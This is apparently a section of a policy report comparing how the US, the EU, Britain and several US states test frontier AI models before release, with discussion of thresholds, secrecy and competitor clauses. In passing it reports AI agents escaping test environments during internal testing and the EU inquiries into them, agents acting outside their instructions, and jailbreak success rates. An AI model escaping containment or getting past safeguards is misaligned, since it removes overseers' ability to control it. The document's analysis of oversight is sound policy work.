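Conner has made the fullest case that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. He argues that the president now controls which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that Congress never explicitly authorised any of this. He thinks that after what happened to Anthropic, every developer has to treat a government request as a threat. Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress article, so they are not independent sources.

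He says that experts across the political spectrum agree with the description, and it has some independent support. In June the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". The AI Now Institute makes a somewhat different complaint, that the framework is secret and, judging from leaks, doesn't address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

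The Congressional Research Service, however, reads the order's text as stopping short of formal licensing, and worries that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Under a licensing system, companies could not decline and still sell their products. Transformer notes that neither frontier companies nor other parts of the government have a legal duty to follow CAISI's findings.

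Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do on the authority of section 3, and the Commerce Department used export controls. Conner's description of the government's conduct as a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c) therefore overstates what the clause promises. But the clause's narrow scope also makes it a weak defence, because a developer deciding whether to delay a launch will care about everything the government could do to it, not just the powers in one order.

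No developer has publicly refused a request, so the main question is still what would happen to one that did. OpenAI may have complied because it feared export controls, because it wanted good relations with a government that buys its products, or because it thought the request was reasonable. Anthropic's case suggests that cooperating doesn't always protect a company, because Anthropic had signed one of the first testing agreements and CAISI had apparently tested its model only days before the controls.

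If critics are right about licensing, that counts against the idea that screening evaluations are the American standard. In an ordinary licensing system, an applicant knows roughly what it has to show. In June 2026, a low score didn't guarantee that a model would stay on the market, and nobody had set a score that would keep it off. The outcome in these two cases depended on whether senior officials objected. The framework may have replaced some of this discretion with a defined cut-off since August, but only the government and the participating companies know whether it has.

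Conner wants Congress to pass a law giving the government a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He worries that under the current arrangement a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without explaining why. Congress hadn't passed such a law when he wrote, and the administration's newer commitments are also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the signatories of the White House Accord, a self-policing agreement from September, and set dates for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls.

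### Money and leadership

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. Transformer puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It puts the British budget at almost six times that total. Both accounts imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million. Britain's institute also has more than three times as many staff.

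A budget of this size limits how thorough the tests can be. If CAISI had spent two full years of funding, at $10 million a year, on its first 40 evaluations alone, each would have cost an average of $500,000. METR's 2024 protocol for a thorough study of autonomous AI systems had a budget of a few million dollars. The comparison is rough because developers and other agencies probably contribute staff and computing power, but most of the 40 evaluations were presumably much less thorough than a full assessment.

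Congress may give the centre more money, though not very much. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. A discussion draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reports that a dispute over another provision had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

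The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the centre's work. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report and adds that, according to a senior Commerce official, the commerce secretary had six months earlier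 invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Independent testing is of little use if nobody heeds the results, and CAISI's apparently minor role in the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions suggests that its lack of influence was already a serious problem.

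The centre's mandate includes two duties that could conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also has it guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An alarming test result about an American model could be awkward for an office that also argues for lighter rules abroad.

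### The halted reports

In June the administration ordered the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the order to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker, but the case for withholding a short verdict seems much weaker.

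In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That work has little to do with hacking or weapons, so the reported concern about misuse doesn't fully explain the halt.

The centre has still published some work. In late November its website listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include a structured risk assessment before training runs and evaluations, as well as before deployment.

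But neither publication reports a pre-release test of an American frontier model, so the public still can't compare the government's results with a developer's own. A company can truthfully say that the government tested its new model without the public knowing whether the results reassured the testers.

### The NSA's double role

The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability, because few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But under the order it also helps to write the benchmark, and its director has the final say on the threshold and, on the most natural reading, decides which models have crossed it. The agency best placed to notice flaws in the benchmark therefore helped to design it.

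The NSA may also want to use the models. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A low cut-off would give the government early access to more models, so the NSA has a reason to set it low. That bias would mostly produce false alarms, each delaying the developer by at most 30 days. The bigger concern is that the NSA might be reluctant to have a developer remove abilities that the agency finds useful for its own operations. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but the order contains no safeguard against it.

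The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding so much sensitive information about unreleased models would be a target for foreign spies. The order makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but leaves the details to the framework.

Many regulators both set a test and judge the results. The FDA does this for medical devices, but it publishes its clearances, and manufacturers can appeal its decisions. The order provides no appeal, and nobody outside the scheme can check whether the cut-off catches the models it should.

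## European, British and US state rules

The US government tests frontier models only when their developers agree. The European Union legally requires testing of the most capable models, but each developer chooses its own cut-offs. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to follow safety procedures the developers write themselves. Britain has an experienced testing body, but no law requires anyone to use it.

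### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. Article 55 of the Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*) requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't name a specific test or set a passing score. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

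The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice criticised this threshold in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the Code assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to raise it, consider measures of capability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

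The compute threshold can also affect how thorough the testing is. There are not enough qualified evaluators to spend a month on each of several hundred models, so a threshold that covered that many would put pressure on regulators to accept less thorough testing.

### The Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

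#### Lighter-touch evaluations

Signatories must run "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3", such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Appendix 3 sets the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Each company chooses what triggers the lighter tests, such as a certain amount of training compute or a planned expansion of access.

These lighter tests are screening evaluations, because a worrying result can lead to a broader study or a full assessment. A good result can reduce the company's work only between full assessments, for instance while a model is still in training. The Code still requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market. In that assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

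Companies doing the full assessment also need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For example, a developer might reuse a laboratory trial of its previous model if the new one is very similar. The developer makes that judgement first, and the regulator may not see it until the new model is about to go on sale.

Appendix 3 addresses many of the weaknesses of quick tests. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as people likely to misuse it. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to spot refusals that artificially lower the score. The appendix also sets the Code's guideline of 20 business days.

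The Code leaves the choice of method largely to the company. It requires some open-ended testing, but lists question sets and benchmarks as acceptable, along with red-teaming and human trials. A company could therefore meet the standard with well-run benchmarks and some expert probing, without testing whether a novice can do more with the model's help.

#### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code's main exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a company compares with an earlier "safe reference model". It applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The new model must meet three conditions:

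- **No new route to harm.** The company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- **No higher scores.** On "light-weight benchmarks" of general and risk-specific abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may also disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
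- **No other warning signs.** The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in measurement and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

If the model qualifies for the exemption, the company doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. It also gets some relief from repeat reporting, but it must still do the internal assessment. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a justification for the comparison.

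A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because companies usually build it to outperform the last one. The exemption is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions, which are also the models most likely to get light checks under the companies' own frameworks.

The chain of comparisons can start from a product that nobody has systematically assessed, as it can under the American 510(k) route for medical devices. A reference model must normally have been through the full process, but a model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can count without it. The Code excludes such a model if the company has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but a lack of evidence of danger is a much weaker assurance of safety than a full assessment.

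Small errors could also accumulate. If a company treats a one-point gain on a benchmark as minor and uses each new model as the reference for the next, the fifth new model could score five points above the original without any external evaluation. Unlike Anthropic's old two-stage policy, the Code doesn't clearly rule this out, because a model with the exemption still completes a reduced version of the full process.

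If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the Code requires the company, within six months, either to find another suitable reference for every model that relied on it or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The rule is sensible, though six months is a long time when a model may already have millions of users.

A company can also go without external evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators could therefore mean that even a flagship model gets only internal testing.

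### Who sets the cut-off in Europe

Under the Code, companies define their own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

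The Code is stricter than a voluntary framework because a signatory must respond if it reaches a tier it has defined. But two signatories could set very different tiers and both comply.

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include all the relevant test results, how the testers scored them and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Five samples won't reveal a rare problem, but they may show that a model was refusing to answer or that the questions had little to do with the danger.

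The Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. If it thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The model could then be in public use for three weeks before the Office has the complete evidence.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Code lets companies decide which of their judgements to disclose. One of her examples is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests, on the assumption that the model might have been able to do the tasks it declined. This avoids the false reassurance that refusals gave in Meta's tests of Llama 3.1, but it may overstate Astra's abilities. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible, but wants a public list of such decisions so that the regulator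 can compare companies and challenge them.

Her criticism is somewhat too strong on this example, since the Code requires companies to tell the AI Office how they scored their tests. It is more persuasive on how much evidence is enough, because a company has to justify its answer but the regulator has no common standard to judge it against.

### The Commission's powers

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings.

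The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can extend to a model's weights and include everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators do. No other regime in this section gives government testers a comparable legal right.

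The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if there are urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. A high score on a dangerous-capability test wouldn't be enough by itself. The Commission would also need to argue, for example, that the company had assessed the risk badly or failed to reduce it.

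#### What the Commission has done

In August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. That number may overstate the interest in safety testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to 29 August, describes one set sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and a separate set sent to leading developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.

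The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission had sent further questions on 6 November. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

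Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them. The voluntary Code states this requirement explicitly, with its two exceptions, but Article 55 does not. If the Commission reads the Act the way Virkkunen does, a company couldn't avoid external testing by refusing to sign the Code, though a court might disagree with that reading.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

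These incidents happened during internal testing, and it is unclear whether the Act applies that early. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Under the Code, however, companies should complete a full assessment before a model goes on sale. These positions are compatible if the Commission means that it won't supervise tests as they happen but will check afterwards whether the company did them properly, in which case most enforcement would come after release.

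The AI Office will need enough experts to check the companies' work. It has a scientific adviser and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In 2025 the Code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with Britain's recruitment as the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

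California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess their models against them and use the results in release decisions. They must follow that framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

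When one of these developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify a test, set a cut-off or require an outside audit. If a company wrote in its framework that a low score on an inexpensive benchmark was enough, it could release a model on that basis and comply fully.

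SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. A developer that promised expert red-teaming and then skipped it to meet a launch date could face a penalty. But the threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the vague wording in many existing frameworks makes that easy. Publishing the frameworks gives some protection, because journalists, customers and rivals can see if a company weakens its own.

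*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53's approach on the grounds that rules written too early could lock in bad methods, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on government bodies to verify their claims. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later.

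Verification is less developed. A year after the law passed, the report still lists several basic choices California has yet to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs a stronger system of evaluators. Until it has one, California can check whether a company follows its published framework, but will find it much harder to tell whether the framework's tests are any good.

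One contributor has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They may understand the practical problems unusually well, but they aren't disinterested judges of how much to trust developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would then have taken a legal risk by ignoring a bad test result, even without a numerical cut-off. The final version dropped that rule and is much closer to California's law, relying mainly on published frameworks and disclosure.

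Illinois's SB 315 also belongs to this group. Ziosi and her co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring both states' approaches. An outside audit could strengthen any such law by showing whether a company did what it promised. But an auditor who checks only compliance with the company's framework would have to approve a weak screen if the framework allowed it.

Different people see the evidence under the European and Californian rules. The AI Office gets a detailed report, including test samples, but the Code requires a public summary only where necessary to deal with systemic risks. California requires publication in every covered case, but the public sees a summary without the underlying results. Although a regulator is better able to find a flaw in a test, the public is better able to notice if the regulator does nothing.

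### Britain's voluntary testing

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The chairs of the EU Code point out that the institute has no regulation to enforce. It can't demand access to a model, set a binding cut-off or order a company to delay a release.

The Institute's reputation has sometimes given it better access than regulators with more formal authority have. In May 2026, while the Commission was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic, the Institute was the only public body in Europe known to have tested the model directly. But a company can withdraw that access at any time. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't let the Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, however, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

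When the Institute does get access, it may have very little time. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was barely enough for its lightest automated tests and left no time for the manual elicitation that is supposed to follow a worrying first result. The Institute may therefore have to replace its careful sequence of tests with a quick one simply because the developer has already chosen a launch date.

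The Institute's findings can still change a release if the developer acts on them. OpenAI could fix the vulnerabilities the Institute found in GPT-5.6, though it didn't cite them as its reason for limiting the launch. If the Institute discovered a serious problem the day before a launch, it could warn the developer and British ministers, but the developer could still release the model.

### What a passing score is worth under each rule

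None of these governments has set an evaluation score at which a model counts as safe to release. Which requirements a company can skip after its model passes an evaluation depends on the jurisdiction and, in Europe, on the type of model.

| Rule | Is testing compulsory? | Who sets the cut-off? | Value of passing a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, new flagship | Yes, with external evaluators if available | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | A first step; the full assessment is still due |
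| EU Code, similarly safe model | Yes, but internal testing is enough | The scores of an earlier model | Enough to skip external evaluators if the other conditions hold |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must follow its own framework | The developer | Whatever the framework says |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | The developer | Whatever the framework says |
| UK voluntary testing | No | Nobody | Whatever the developer decides |

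The European exemption comes closest to making a screen legally sufficient, but the company must still do an internal assessment. Under the Code, a screen is only a first step for flagship models. California and New York let developers decide whether a screen is enough, but can punish them for breaking their own commitments. In Britain, developers can ignore the British testers without breaking any rule.

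The Code's requirements for flagships are the strictest of these, but their effect depends heavily on how strictly the AI Office applies them. If the Office accepts weak justifications, a company could call a set of benchmarks a full assessment, and the European rule would be little stricter than California's. The Office has had its powers only since August, and its first known inquiries concern copyright, general safety practices and escaped agents. It has not yet said publicly whether any company's pre-release testing was good enough.

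## Uniform thresholds and fairness between developers

In the United States, and largely in Europe, developers choose their own cut-offs, so one company might send a model for full assessment that another would have passed. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for rules that apply to every frontier developer. Common rules sound fairer and could also be stricter, but "uniform" can refer to the capability threshold, the test or the risk a company is allowed to leave in place, and making one of these equal often makes another unequal.

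### Three meanings of "uniform"

A uniform capability threshold requires every developer to strengthen its safeguards or stop once its model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as coach a novice through making a pathogen. A uniform test and cut-off require every developer to run the same questions and send any model that scores above the cut-off to specialists. A uniform limit on residual risk allows every developer to release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is below that limit.

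Suppose two models are equally good at hacking and get the same score on a screen. One company keeps the weights on its own servers, and its safeguards let through 50 of every 1,000 misuse attempts. The other publishes the weights, and users remove the safeguards, so all 1,000 attempts get through. A common threshold or cut-off treats the two models identically. A residual-risk limit of 100 unblocked attempts per 1,000 would let the first company release its model and stop the second. A regulator using thresholds alone would have to set a much lower one for open-weight models to get equal risk, and their developers would call that unfair.

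The twentyfold figure applies to single attempts. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting past the first company's safeguards at least once, which reduces the closed model's advantage to a factor of about 1.6. The company can restore much of that advantage by noticing the repeated attempts and closing the account, which it can do only because it runs the model itself.

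Computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), thinks developers can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so, by using every available layer of protection. He considers open-weight models hard to safeguard at all, but he also expects trouble from closed models with poor safeguards. The strength of safeguards can vary widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks on four frontier models produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) against the two weakest and none against the two strongest.

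Even under the same test, unequal elicitation can put equally dangerous models on opposite sides of the threshold. Governments also haven't agreed on a common test. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its methods and those of its American counterpart weren't standardised. A shared test would address that complaint, but it would also give every developer the same target to train towards.

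Residual risk is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. It requires estimates of how many people will try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards will fail and how much damage will follow. An equal limit for each company also doesn't limit the total risk. If each company were allowed a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three companies were at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%, assuming the risks were independent. With ten companies it would be about 40%.

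### How a common bar can end up low

When an industry negotiates its own standard, the members with the weakest practices have to agree to it, so the standard may require only what most of them already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the median framework a score of 18%, and a framework combining every company's best practices a score of 54%. A common standard could fall anywhere in that range without requiring a practice that no company already has, though the ratings cover written policies, not cut-offs.

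A vague standard is also easy to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that subjective words like "significant" may make it hard to compare biosafety benchmarks across organisations. Twelve companies could adopt identical wording and still set twelve different thresholds. The Forum suggests that they agree on a definition of "significant", which would be more useful than sharing only the wording.

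But common rules can set a higher standard than existing practice, as the European Code's guideline on testing time does. The risk of a low standard is probably greatest when companies write the rules themselves and any of them can withdraw.

Several weeks of expert red-teaming is a minor expense for OpenAI but might be unaffordable for a start-up with 50 staff. A regulator who wants a uniform standard may therefore lower it for everyone or exempt small companies. California exempts them from its main duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. METR's draft template instead bases lighter treatment on the model's capabilities. That seems better, because a small company can build a dangerous model, especially if it starts from another developer's published weights.

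Even an exemption based on ability can fail if it covers models "behind the frontier" without specifying how capable they can be. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that gap held for hacking, then around the start of 2027 open models would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September. They would still be behind the frontier if closed models had improved by then. METR's template avoids this problem by tying its marks to fixed scores from early 2024.

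### Competitor clauses

A company can also relax its own safeguard requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows this in a given field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

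The reasoning is about marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model that writes working exploits, withholding a second one protects very few people and mainly causes its developer to lose customers. Meta used a similar idea in its 2025 framework when it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

OpenAI's conditions prevent the crudest race to the bottom, but they could still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, although the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 5% to 40%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

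Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as they can under the European exemption for similarly safe models, but here each company can build on its rivals' increases as well as its own. If the rule allows each release to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, the tenth successive release could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting model (1.1^10) without any company breaking the rule. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with web search alone, would prevent this drift, but after a few years almost every model might exceed it, including harmless replacements for products already on sale. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a harmonised approach across the industry. A shared baseline would at least stop each company from choosing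 one that suits it.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and it loses its influence over customers, researchers and lawmakers. But the condition works badly if every company adopts it. When three companies are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even though each is then under the most pressure to cut its testing short.

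Anthropic still chose to slow down in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as calling six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". The delay is evidence that a company in a close race can choose to wait. The statement about stopping is much weaker than the old pledge, because it depends on Anthropic changing its mind about the whole technology rather than on whether a particular model has adequate safeguards.

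### How a common bar can be stricter

A binding rule that applies to every developer removes the commercial advantage of testing less than rivals. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $100 million in delayed sales if its rivals also wait, and $500 million if they launch and take its customers. Its board might accept the first loss but not the second. Under a common rule, the board would face only the first, so companies might agree together to a stricter threshold than any of them would adopt alone.

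In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. They explain that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of three frontier companies in a race and a government that caps each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. The model assumes that the cap lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 40%. The same proportional cut in cumulative hazard would lower an initial chance of 25% to 10%. The 75% and 40% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the paper treats them as illustrative judgements.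 Because they are inputs, they can't show that a cap would work, but the model can trace what follows if a cap is that effective.

The racing argument can also be overstated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, although no common rule required the delay. Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers Anthropic's own "top" woefully inadequate. If he is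 right, copying it wouldn't make the industry safe.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough either. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he wants mandatory testing by the government or third parties, with authorities able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He and OpenAI therefore agree that a company's restraint should not depend on its rivals' goodwill, but OpenAI's post, unlike Amodei's proposal, doesn't say who would make a company stop.

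### The conflict of interest

Large developers may also favour strict rules because the rules would burden their rivals more. A company with billions in revenue can pay a fixed testing bill more easily than a smaller one, and open-weight developers would find it almost impossible to provide safeguards that users can't remove.

Two people interviewed by Tom's Hardware suspect that the companies are partly motivated by commercial interest. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting them "basically form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies asked for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. Both also think the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

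The timing looks awkward for Anthropic. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. In it he paired safety legislation with three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so the delay evidently didn't alarm investors, though one day's price movement can have many causes. OpenAI reportedly also supports restricting Chinese access to chips.

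When judging a rule, it is more useful to ask whom it would bind first than why someone proposed it. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. That would mostly slow the leading laboratories, including his own, Anthropic, which has already started a voluntary 14-day wait. Chip controls do little to hinder Anthropic but greatly hinder its Chinese rivals. A legislator could accept the waiting period and be sceptical of chip controls without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

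Open-weight developers have a conflict of interest too. Their products are cheaper and give customers more control, and they would gain from rules that ignored how easily people can remove the safeguards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology interviewed in the same article, rejects the argument that models without safeguards are worth having because they help security researchers. She thinks the harmful uses outweigh the benefits once anyone can download such a model.

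Von Thun prefers rules like the EU's AI Act, which involve more people in deciding what is acceptable. This helps with the general duties, but it helps less than he suggests with the thresholds, because the Code of Practice leaves each company to define its own risk tiers.

### A secret cut-off

The US government's cut-off for its voluntary cyber screen is classified. Officials could still apply the same cut-off to every developer, but a developer that doesn't know it can't plan for it, and outsiders can't check that it was applied evenly.

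Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning from the results. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the scheme's real use may be to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. These are good reasons to hide the questions and results. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, though a company that knew it was 50 might be tempted to submit a version that scored 49. Testers can reduce that risk by eliciting the model's capabilities themselves.

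De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government's export controls have long used published thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, such as key lengths and processor speeds, while its assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the same for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. This is harder for AI because hacking ability has no natural unit like the bits in an encryption key. A published cutoff score on a public test would be the closest equivalent, but developers could then train for the test.

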